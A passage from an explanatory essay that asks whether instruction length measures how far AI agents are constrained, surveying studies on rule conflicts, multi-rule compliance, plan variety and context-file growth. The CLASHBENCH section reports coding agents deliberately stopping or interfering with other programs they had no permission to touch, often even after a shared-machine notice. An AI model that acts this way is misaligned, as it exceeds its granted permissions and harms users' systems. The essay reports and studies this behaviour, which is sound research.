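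Xu and Wu then repeated the runs with a 34-word sentence added to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagree and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped and all tests passed. The added sentence would barely increase a length count, yet it reversed most of the agents' choices. The request to report inconsistencies probably didn't cause the reversal, since Claude Code had reported nearly all the inconsistencies before and still followed the file.

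In all 40 projects, the file was the outdated source. A team that has just written down a new convention and wants the agent to update old code to match it would instead need the file to take precedence over the code. Someone has to know which source is out of date before deciding which one the agent should follow.

### Recording conflicts beside the length

Researchers who report instruction length should also report conflicts between rules, because adding a rule that contradicts another can make the instructions longer but constrain the agent less. The steps below extend the labelling procedure suggested in the previous section.

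1. Compare the rules that govern the same action, including rules in different files and in tool definitions.
2. For each pair, describe a situation in which no action satisfies both rules. If there is no such situation, the rules don't contradict each other.
3. Note any exception, order of precedence or fallback that settles the conflict.
4. Report the number of unsettled pairs and the number of separate causes. For Claude Code's to-do tool, these would be four and one.
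5. Estimate how often the situation arises.

Some pairs of rules fail together even though an action could satisfy both. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested 231 pairs of instructions, of which 15 were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. The paper reports that about 12% of the other 216 pairs failed together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. This estimate is doubtful because it lies just outside the paper's confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. In one such pair, the model never produced both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions. These failures reduce how much the rules constrain an agent in practice, but they need a separate list because the rules' texts don't contradict each other. Mismatches between a rule and existing code also need a separate list, and a researcher can find them only by inspecting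 the project.

Comparing pairs can also miss a contradiction among three rules. Suppose a shop limits refunds to $50 and vouchers to $40, but requires them to total at least $100. An agent can follow any two of these rules but not all three, because the two limits allow at most $90.

Language models can suggest possible conflicts, but a person should check each suggestion and read a sample of the rules the models didn't flag. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) asked two models which existing rules conflicted with a new one. Of 11 pairs that the researchers had written to conflict, one model found nine and the other found five. In five attempts each, neither model found a real conflict between two rules that shared no vocabulary. Dos Santos and colleagues found that models also raise false alarms.

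Other conflicts arise only during use. In an example from *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026), a user tells the model to leave out the names of people who sent messages, and later asks who sent one. A record based on an agent's first request can't include such a conflict, so it should list the texts the researcher compared.

For the shop's two rules, the entry could read: "The two rules total 16 words and have one unresolved contradiction, over damaged items. For a damaged $200 order, the constraint is 0.75 if the cap applies, 0.50 if the damage rule applies, and 0.24 if the agent may choose." If every order cost $200 and 2% arrived damaged, letting the agent choose would lower the average constraint only from 0.746 to 0.736. But the agent could pay out four times the cap on each damaged order.

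## Checking whether the agent follows a longer text

Even if no two rules in a text contradict each other, the text constrains an agent only as far as the agent follows it. If models follow a smaller share of their rules as the list grows, a rule count will overstate how tightly a long text limits them.

### Ten to 160 rules at once

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. Eliav presented the rules in four formats, such as running prose and a table, and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. He ran each combination 20 times, for 960 essays per model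 and 4,800 in total.

The table shows the percentage of essays that satisfied every rule. Each model's figure is based on 160 essays. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical model that follows each rule 97% of the time.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
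| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaginary model | 73.7 | 54.4 | 29.6 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Only 4 of the 800 essays written with 80 rules satisfied all of them, and none of the 1,600 essays written with 120 or 160 rules did. Full compliance had collapsed by 80 rules in every format. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, but Eliav published the code and the models' replies, so others can check the counts.

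Where the rules were placed affected how many of them some models followed, which a length count does not measure. Moving a list of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered the share that Gemini Flash followed by 8.7 points. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

A year earlier, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) had tested even longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required words, and measured the share that appeared. At 500, even the best models included only 68%. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity* that the models declined in different ways. OpenAI's o3 followed almost every rule up to a certain number and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily. So how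 well a model follows 50 rules is a poor guide to how well it will follow 200.

### Following most rules but not all

A model that almost never satisfies a whole list may still follow most of it. Suppose an agent follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and breaking one rule doesn't affect its chance of breaking another. Then:

- the chance that it follows all of them is *pⁿ*
- the average number it follows is *n* × *p*

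If *p* is 0.97, a shop that lengthened its policy from 10 such rules to 80 would see at least one breach in about 91% of conversations instead of 26%. But the agent would follow about 78 rules per conversation on average, roughly 68 more than before. The longer policy constrains the agent more overall, though the shop might prefer the shorter one if any single breach is expensive.

The 2025 test shows the same thing at a larger scale. Including 68% of a 500-word list means including 340 words, which is more than a 300-word list contains.

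In practice, *p* doesn't stay constant. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied all 10 rules in 93.8% of essays, which corresponds to following each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have satisfied all 80 rules in about 60% of essays, but it never did. If its failures were independent, the results for 20 and 40 rules correspond to rates of 98.6% and 96.5%. At those rates, it followed an average of 9.9 of 10 rules, 19.7 of 20 and 38.6 of 40, so the number of rules it followed rose while the share fell.

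With 80 or more rules, the share of perfect essays can't show how many rules the models followed. Eliav plots the share of rules each model followed when it had 160, but the per-rule compliance figures he gives are differences between formats or placements. He also says the collapse by 80 rules appears when he counts only the five fixed rules. Small failure rates on each rule can't explain that, because a model that followed each of five rules 95% of the time would still satisfy all five in 77% of essays. At least one of the five must have failed much more often. The word-count range is a plausible candidate, because dozens of required words have to fit inside it, but the paper doesn't identify the rule. If one rule failed every time and the others never did, a model would follow 79 of 80 rules and still have no perfect essays.

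The number of rules obeyed can also stop rising as more are added. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules, many of them harder than including a word. One required each sentence to be longer than the last, and another required a hidden message. The average share of rules followed was about 72% for a single rule, and each further rule multiplied it by about 0.922. The models therefore followed about 3.3 rules when they had 8 and only about 3.5 when they had 12. If this pattern held beyond 12 rules, which Vasileva didn't test, adding more would slightly reduce the number followed.

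Some of these failures came from the test's conditions. For instance, about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable tasks were refusals. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed 80% of its rules across all the tests. The point at which extra rules stop helping therefore depends on the model and on how hard the rules are.

### Are failures independent?

Vasileva tested the independence assumption by measuring how often two rules failed in the same reply. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always fail together, the average across 601 pairs was 0.07. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depended on the same feature of the reply, such as its number of sentences. The shop's rules could fail together in the same way, since an agent that refunds a $200 order in full after 40 days breaks both the $50 cap and the 30-day limit.

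The failures of OpenAI's GPT-4o on different rules are also close to independent. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the model followed 85% of its rules when given ten, according to Kutomanov's summary. If its failures were fully independent, it would follow all ten 20% of the time, and it did so 21% of the time.

But even if failures within a reply are nearly independent, adding other rules can change how often an agent follows a given one. GPT-4o followed 94% of rules when it had only one at a time. At that rate, it would have followed all ten rules in 54% of replies, but it did so in only 21%. Kutomanov reports a larger drop for a coding rule that limited lines to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time alone and 2% of the time alongside five other rules. One of the other rules required a licence notice, which may have had lines over the limit, but this is a guess.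 Researchers therefore have to measure how often an agent follows each rule when it is given the whole text.

The multiplication also gives the wrong result if *p* is an average over different models. When given eight rules, Vasileva's 15 models followed 41% of them on average. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but the models followed all eight rules 5.7% of the time. Strong models produced most of the perfect replies, and an average that includes weak models hides this.

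### One rule in a growing context file

Writing an essay is very different from the work of a coding agent. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 sessions of Claude Code on programming tasks. The context file contained an instruction to begin every function (a named block of code) that the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without a context file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so the comments in the other sessions were a response to the instruction.

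McMillan varied four features of the files. The percentages below are the share of functions with the required comment, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main test project.

| Feature | Variants | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter of the way down, middle, three quarters, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
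| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence for no effect is strongest for length and contradiction, where the results were about 10 and 19 times as likely, respectively, if the feature made no difference as under the alternative McMillan specified. For position and number of files, he could rule out only effects larger than about 6 percentage points.

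The agent therefore followed the rule just as often when the file around it was 20 times as long, which is a reason to count rules instead of words. McMillan didn't measure whether the agent followed the other instructions in the file, so the study can't show whether a longer file constrained the agent more overall. The result is also consistent with Eliav's, because a model can follow one rule at a steady rate while its chance of following all the rules falls.

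The task affected compliance more than the file did. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page but only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. The odds of compliance, meaning the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it, were about 5.6% lower with each further function. An agent that started at 80% and declined at this rate would be at about 64% by its fifteenth function. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't set out to test it, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent can become less likely to follow a rule during a long job, even if a longer file doesn't have that effect.

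Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, followed the same rule in the same file 54.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6. A compliance rate measured with one model on one job can't safely be assumed to apply to a different model or job.

### A dip at 27 words

In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) reports that models follow a rule least well in prompts of medium length. He asked nine models to explain concepts such as photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, using prompts that ranged from about 2 words to 135. Three other language models scored how closely each answer kept to the limit. The average score was 8.1 out of 10 for the 2-word prompts, 6.5 for prompts of about 27 words and 8.0 for the longest ones.

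The result has little bearing on agents. Even the longest prompt was about a sixth of the 818 words in the median project that Zarzycki examined, and each test had one rule and one answer. A 2-word prompt also can't fit both a topic and a 35-word limit, so the high score at that length may only mean that models answer short questions briefly.

The paper's figures are inconsistent too. It reports an average score of 6.5 out of 10 for 27-word prompts, but elsewhere reports scores between 0.08 and 0.29 out of 1 for individual models at that length. It also describes a 24-word answer as near-perfect, although that answer would score 4 or 5 out of 10 under the paper's scoring guide.

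Baxi removed phrases that encouraged comprehensive, detailed and helpful answers from the system prompts, and reports that compliance with the word limit rose sharply. This test would be worth repeating with agents. If the result holds up, deleting text can make a model follow a remaining rule more closely, the opposite of what one would expect from instruction length alone.

### What the tests leave out

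Most of the rules in these tests are about wording and format, because a program can check those. An agent's most important rules are often about money, permissions or privacy, and models may follow those more or less reliably than the rules tested. As rules were added in Vasileva's tests, compliance with rules about a reply's structure fell about twice as fast, relative to its initial level, as compliance with rules about words and letters. Models obeyed a ban on a particular word about 90% of the time overall. They might obey bans on actions as often, but avoiding a word is much simpler than recognising which commands could delete a customer's records.

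The tests also apply every rule at once. An agent's rules often apply only in certain situations, so a policy file with 80 rules may place fewer than 80 demands on any one reply. *AGENTIF* (2025) uses instructions for agents that average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints, or roughly 145 words per constraint. At that rate, 160 constraints would take about 23,000 words. Kutomanov reports that the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of these instructions, and that models had most trouble with complex sets of conditions and with tool descriptions. This is well below the 59% to 94% that Eliav's models achieved with ten simple rules, but the *AGENTIF* models are older, so harder rules may explain only part of the gap.

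Unlike a model writing one essay, an agent also gets chances to correct its mistakes. A harness can reject a faulty reply, as Valente's Ark does, and the agent can review its own work. However, when Vasileva asked models to check and revise their answers, the share of answers that satisfied every rule rose by only 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. A program's checks may help more than a model's own review.

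The limits may be considerably higher for newer models. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the 500-word test on 2026 models and claims a tenfold improvement in about a year. Arize sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Eliav, Vasileva and McMillan didn't test the strongest models available in October 2026, so the collapse by 80 rules may not apply to them.

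### Discounting a rule count

Kutomanov proposes measuring how many rules a model can handle, then comparing the load of any prompt with that capacity. In his test, each rule required GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. This method would save researchers from testing every text separately, but it requires rules of equal difficulty, and in *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o's success with single rules ranged from 62% for a rule about the count of a specific character to 100% for a rule against commas.

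It is safer to measure how well an agent follows each rule within the full policy. The following method is a suggestion based on these studies, and nobody has validated it on working agents.

1. Write test cases in which each rule applies, and run the agent on them repeatedly with the full text.
2. Record each rule's compliance rate, which is the share of those runs in which the agent obeyed it.
3. Run the same cases without the text, because the agent may already behave as the rule requires.
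4. Subtract the second rate from the first for each rule, and add up the differences.

A program should check compliance wherever possible. In the ten-rule test of GPT-4o, a language model acting as judge passed 66% of replies as fully compliant, while a program passed 21%.

Suppose the shop tests the six rules in its 120-word refund policy and gets these invented results:

| Rule | Followed with the policy | Followed without it | Difference |
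|---|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than $50 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Check the delivery date first | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| No refund after 30 days | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Greet the customer by name | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Apologise once | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Never share personal data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5.57** | **3.70** | **1.87** |

The agent follows 5.57 of the six rules on average, but the policy accounts for only 1.87 of them. The rule on personal data adds nothing to the 1.87 because the agent never shared any data even without the rule. In McMillan's reference condition, the rule on the "// @tracked" comment would count as 0.68 of a rule, since compliance rose from zero to 67.7%.

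The total still gives every rule the same weight, so the shop should also look at the rates for its most important rules. At 98% compliance, 1,000 orders to which the cap applies would include about 20 overpayments. If the 98% came from only 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 90% and nearly 100%, so the number of overpayments could be anywhere from a few to about 100. The shop would need many more runs to test the cap than to test the greeting.

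## Testing the count against what the agent does

Compliance rates measure how often an agent obeys each rule, but not how many choices it still has. To find out whether a word count or a rule count tracks discretion, a researcher has to compare it with how much the agent's behaviour varies. Huber and colleagues could check their word counts only by reading some of the bills, whereas researchers can run an AI agent on the same job repeatedly.

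The proposed test is to fix the model, the tools and the task, change only the instruction text, and record how many different courses of action the agent takes. If length measures constraint, longer texts should lead to fewer courses of action. The design below borrows parts from published experiments, but none of the studies discussed here carried out all of it on agents.

### A design for the test

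1. Choose a task that the agent could complete in several acceptable ways. Keep the model, harness release, tools and permissions the same throughout.
2. Write texts that vary in length and in number of rules separately, so that some long texts contain few rules and some short ones contain many.
3. Run the agent at least 20 times with each text and 20 times with none, starting from an identical copy of the environment each time.
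4. Describe each run as a plan, meaning the few decisions that matter for the task, and count the distinct plans.
5. List plans that break a rule separately, because they show disobedience, not discretion.

The second step could follow the design of *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), which uses 18 versions of the prompt for each of 24 coding tasks. Nine of the versions keep the objective, the acceptance criteria and the test command word for word, and one of those nine adds verbose repetition. If a version like that reduced the number of plans, the extra words would have narrowed the agent's behaviour without adding a rule.

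Each text needs many runs because agents vary a good deal even when the text stays the same. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave two coding agents 20 attempts each at an identical research task on immigration and support for social policy. One agent produced between 14 and 107 valid estimates per attempt, and the other between 2 and 58. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats one run as one draw and recommends comparing outcomes item by item. Here, that means comparing texts within each task before averaging over tasks. Every text also needs the same number of runs, since more runs tend to turn up more plans.

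Deciding when two plans are the same is harder. For the shop's refund agent, a plan could consist of the refund amount, grouped into $50 bands, whether the agent sends a replacement, and whether it passes the case to a person. Narrower bands would produce more plans, so the researcher should choose the band width before looking at the results.

Computer code poses a further problem because two programs can look different but do the same thing. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a language model describes what each program does under eleven standard headings, which is meant to give programs that work alike nearly identical descriptions. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) instead run the programs on the same inputs and group those with identical outputs. Their method depends less on a model's judgment but would miss differences in how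 an agent reached the output, such as whether it deleted files along the way.

A count of plans also treats a rare plan the same as a common one. Jia and colleagues use entropy, which takes frequency into account:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of runs in group *i*, and an entropy of 0 means that every run behaved alike. If an agent splits 20 runs evenly between two plans, its entropy is 0.69. If it follows one plan 19 times and the other once, its entropy is 0.20, although it still used two plans. Reporting both the entropy and the number of plans would show whether a text removed options or only made some of them rare.

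### Uniform behaviour without a rule

Low variety in an agent's behavior doesn't prove that the text constrains it, because the model may default to one behavior anyway. Jia and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write a program that removes "repeating" connections from a network. The instruction could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or only the extra copies. The model wrote 20 programs, and all of them removed only the extra copies, even though an example in the text illustrated the other reading.

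A clearer instruction, to keep only connections that appear exactly once, made the model consistently write programs of the other kind. The number of groups of programs stayed at one, even though the new wording had reversed what the programs did. Researchers should therefore record which plans an agent follows as well as how many.

As with compliance rates, the runs without the text provide the baseline. If the refund agent follows nine plans without the policy and three with it, the policy has probably ruled some out.

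Models often do what a rule would require even without the rule. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, the models met a requirement at least 98% of the time although the prompt didn't mention it. For requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the figure was 65.2%. But when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, compliance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% if the prompt left the requirement out. A rule that makes no difference when tested on one version may therefore prevent a drop in compliance after the next update.

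Removing the text removes words as well as rules, and words can narrow behaviour without forbidding anything. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that the standard markers around chat messages are enough to make a model's answers less varied. Replacing the text with neutral text of the same length, such as facts about the shop's history, would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the words. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) includes both comparisons, with some coding agents receiving a placebo text and others none.

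The variety in an agent's behavior can also understate the freedom its instructions leave, because the agent may never use many of the options it is permitted. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), system prompts that asked for imaginative answers made models' responses only slightly more varied, and still far less varied than people's.

### Six invented texts, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent performs one task 20 times with each of six texts and never breaks a rule. The last three columns rank the texts from lowest to highest on each measure.

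| Text | Words | Rules | Distinct plans | Rank by words | Rank by rules | Rank by plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 120 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 600 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| E | 1,200 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 2,400 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* texts and a difference *d* between each text's two ranks, the formula is:

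ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For words and plans, the squared differences are 25, 0, 4, 9, 4 and 4, which add up to 46. The correlation is 1 − 276/210, or −0.31. For rules and plans, they are 25, 9, 9, 25, 0 and 0, which add up to 68, and the correlation is 1 − 408/210, or −0.94. In this example, texts with more rules almost always lead to fewer plans, while longer texts have only a weak tendency to do so.

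The baseline would show whether a text had any effect. If the agent also followed nine plans without a text, text A would not have reduced the number it followed. The baseline wouldn't change either correlation, because it is the same for all six texts.

Six cases are very weak evidence. If word count were unrelated to plans, 28% of the 720 possible orderings would give a correlation of −0.31 or lower. A researcher would need about 40 texts for a correlation of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

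The result for rules looks much stronger, since only 6 of the 720 orderings give −0.94 or lower. But its lead over words could easily change. If text F had led to two plans instead of six, the correlations would be −0.71 for words and −0.83 for rules. Twenty runs could easily miss several rare plans, so one text's count could plausibly change. The example also uses only one task and one model, and either measure might do better with a different task or model.

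### Specifications with more or less detail

*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) directly tested how prompt length affects the variety of generated images. It used long prompts in full, then only their first three sentences, then only the first. With six images per prompt, longer versions consistently gave less varied images in every model tested. Each longer version contained the shorter one and mostly added details of the desired picture. Set inclusion predicts that length and constraint will increase together under these conditions. Agent instructions also contain permissions, repetition and facts, so they may not show the same pattern.

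Jia and colleagues had models write 20 short programs for each of several hundred coding problems, and measured the entropy before and after rewording the problems in different ways. The table gives their results for GPT-4o on two standard problem sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Rewording | HumanEval+: change in length | HumanEval+: entropy | MBPP+: change in length | MBPP+: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
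| None | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Model asked to resolve any ambiguity | −4% | 0.17 | +2% | 0.19 |
| Clarifying questions and answers added | +262% | 0.10 | +577% | 0.09 |
| SpecFix, the researchers' own method | +66% | 0.03 | +237% | 0.03 |

Adding a lot of text did go with less variety. But SpecFix left less variety than the clarifying questions did while adding much less text, because it aims each change at a difference between the programs the model had written. Some of its advantage is built in, because it accepts a rewording only if the entropy falls. The comparison is also rough because the entropy covers all the problems but the change in length covers only the reworded ones.

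Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) ran a similar test on agents in *AfterVibe*, but did not measure variety, which a complete test would require. They used a language model to write specifications of 72 past changes to a company's software. A fresh agent then rebuilt each change from the specification alone, and graders scored the result from 0 to 6 for how well it matched the original's behaviour and intent. Results scored 4.81 with specifications averaging 2,117 characters, 5.06 with those averaging 6,960, and 5.55 with those averaging 11,836.

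Longer specifications therefore brought the agent closer to the original, as the length claim predicts. But the longest ones also contained 63% of the distinctive names and values in the original code, compared with 24% for the shortest. Content also mattered when length was similar. The developers' own summaries averaged 2,129 characters, almost the same as the shortest specifications, but scored only 4.23.

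Paltenghi and Chandra ran the agent three times per task with the middle-length specification and compared the resulting code. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pairs of successful attempts averaged 0.89 and pairs of failed attempts 0.86. They suggest that gaps in a specification lead separate runs to the same wrong solution. This is the habit problem again, since the runs were alike even where the text left something open. Repeating the runs with the shortest and longest specifications, and comparing the agent's plans as well as the characters in its code, would test whether length reduces discretion.

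### Coding agents with and without context files

Studies of context files include the baseline that *AfterVibe* lacks, but they measure success and effort. Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files raised costs without significantly changing success. They also tested files written by developers. For the 138 tasks that had developer-written files, the table gives the share solved and, in brackets, the average cost per task.

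| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |

The average success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with no file, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a file's length and either success or cost.

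The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. This is the study's closest evidence that the files constrain agents, because the choice of tool seems to follow the text. Some of the difference may arise because projects whose files mention uv are also set up for it. Gloaguen and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so their data can't show how many different plans an agent would have followed over repeated runs.

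Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code 15 tasks and Codex 17, from three Python projects, and ran each task three times per condition. The agents had no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of topic files that they could read when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 58.8% without a context file, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the topic files.

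None of these differences was significant. Khatri puts the effect on success below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but in his simulation, a study of this size detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The results are compatible with no effect but don't rule out a moderate one.

Neither study found a clear difference in success with context files, but their results on effort differ. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents took more steps with a file, while Codex made about 32 tool calls per run in all of Khatri's conditions. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri summarises, reported shorter running times and less output with context files.

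Khatri suggests that such disagreements arise because an effect can show up only on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, and a task near one agent's limit may be easy or impossible for another. Six of his 15 shared tasks were near the limit for exactly one of the two agents. But he describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as belonging to the Claude family, although they also tested Codex and Qwen Code, so a difference between agent families can't explain the whole disagreement.

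The context file for one of Khatri's projects includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without any context, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. The average fell to 2.44 with the whole file in the prompt and to 1.67 when the agent could read the same content on demand. Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, and it comes from a handful of tasks. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for rule counts as well as word counts, because the warning states a fact and doesn't forbid anything.

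Khatri's pass rates don't show how many different plans the agents followed. He offers his transcripts on request, so someone could compare the plans, although three runs can reveal at most three different ones.

### Eighteen words about a shared machine

A few words can change an agent's behaviour without controlling it. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which a program already running holds something the agent needs, such as disk space or a network port. The agent can stop that program but does not have permission to do so. Across 17 models and three harnesses, agents deliberately interfered with the program in 57.1% of runs.

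The researchers then added an 18-word notice that the machine was shared, with a request to "avoid affecting existing processes or workloads". The notice lowered deliberate interference by 6.93 percentage points, with a fall in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and harness. But agents with the notice still interfered in 49.9% of runs. They recognised conflicts about as often as before. The main change was that they acted on their own less often and left more decisions to the user.

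In a separate condition, the added text instead authorised the agent to stop local processes if necessary, and interference rose by 7.71 points. Both additions would register as tighter control in a word count, but counting rules and permissions separately would distinguish them. Even a correct label would overstate the notice's effect, because if the notice is a rule, agents broke it in about half of their runs.

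Most cases had only one run per condition, and Xie and colleagues say that stronger claims about cause would need repeated trials. Twenty runs of each case, with and without the notice, would show whether the notice stops interference entirely in a few cases or makes it slightly less likely in many. The agent would have fewer courses of action in cases where interference stopped entirely, but where it only became less likely, the agent would have the same courses of action and choose some of them less often.

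## Interpreting growth and shrinkage over time

People also compare a text's length with that of its earlier versions. If the instructions for coding agents have tripled in length, developers may be constraining their agents more tightly, but that depends on why the instructions grew.

### Growth in 1,867 projects

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions through the saved history of context files in 1,867 public projects. A program split every version of a file into single commands, leaving out headings, code and tables, and matched each command to the same or a similar one in the next version. An instruction's lifetime runs from the commit that added it to the commit in which it disappeared, or to the end of the history if it never did. The study covers 247,694 lifetimes.

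At its peak, the average file had 226% more instructions than in its first version. Instructions were only about 5% longer by the end, so the files grew mainly by gaining rules. But the median file grew by only about 19%, and 27% of the projects lost instructions. A few files that start very small can greatly raise the average. If nine files stay the same and one grows from 2 instructions to 50, the average growth is 240%. The number of instructions therefore tripled on average in this sample, but it did not triple in most of the files.

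Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had already found that context files change mostly through frequent small additions. Chakrabarti took his projects from their list, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.

Most of the removed instructions (67.2%) disappeared in wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75% of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Only 5% of the commit messages for these rewrites described the file as too long or in need of trimming. In 52 files with a long enough record, the number of instructions rose by 4.8% per commit after the rewrite, compared with 2.8% before it. Measurements taken just before and just after a rewrite would therefore suggest that control had fallen sharply, while a series starting just after it would suggest that control was tightening quickly.

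### Why rules accumulate

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule:

1. The agent makes a mistake, and someone adds a rule against it. This is quick and cheap.
2. The writer doesn't record the reason. Only 0.9% of the instructions contain a phrase such as "because" or "so that".
3. As people make further changes, they forget the reason.
4. Someone later wonders whether the file still needs the rule. Without the reason, they can find out only by removing it and testing the agent.
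5. Removing the rule could bring the mistake back at once, while the cost of keeping it is small and spread out, so it stays.

Testing is hard because rules can overlap. The shop's refund policy states its $50 cap twice. Deleting either sentence changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary if tested one at a time, but deleting both removes the cap. To be certain, a maintainer would have to test every combination of rules. Ten rules have 1,024 combinations, and the 39 instructions in the median file have about 550 billion. If a note explained that the second sentence only repeats the first, the maintainer would know without testing that only one is needed.

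Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026), a guide for developers, describes the same habit. Somebody adds a rule after a model makes a mistake, and the rule stays when a new model comes out. The guide gives no data on how common this is.

### The deletion model

Chakrabarti estimated the chance that a commit deletes a rule of a given age:

chance of deletion = *s* × *e*^(−*ba*)

Here *a* is the number of commits to the file since the rule was added, *s* is 0.072 and *b* is 0.222. The chance halves every ln 2/*b* commits, or about 3.1. It is 5.8% at the first commit after the rule was added and 0.8% at the tenth. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives the share of rules that nobody ever deletes:

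(1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.046) × (1 − 0.037) × … ≈ 0.745

The 74.5% comes from a model that accounts only for deletions made one at a time, not for wholesale rewrites. About half of all the instructions had disappeared by the end of the recorded histories, mostly through rewrites.

Between rewrites, the number of rules grows roughly in a straight line:

rules in the file ≈ rules added per commit × 0.745 × number of commits

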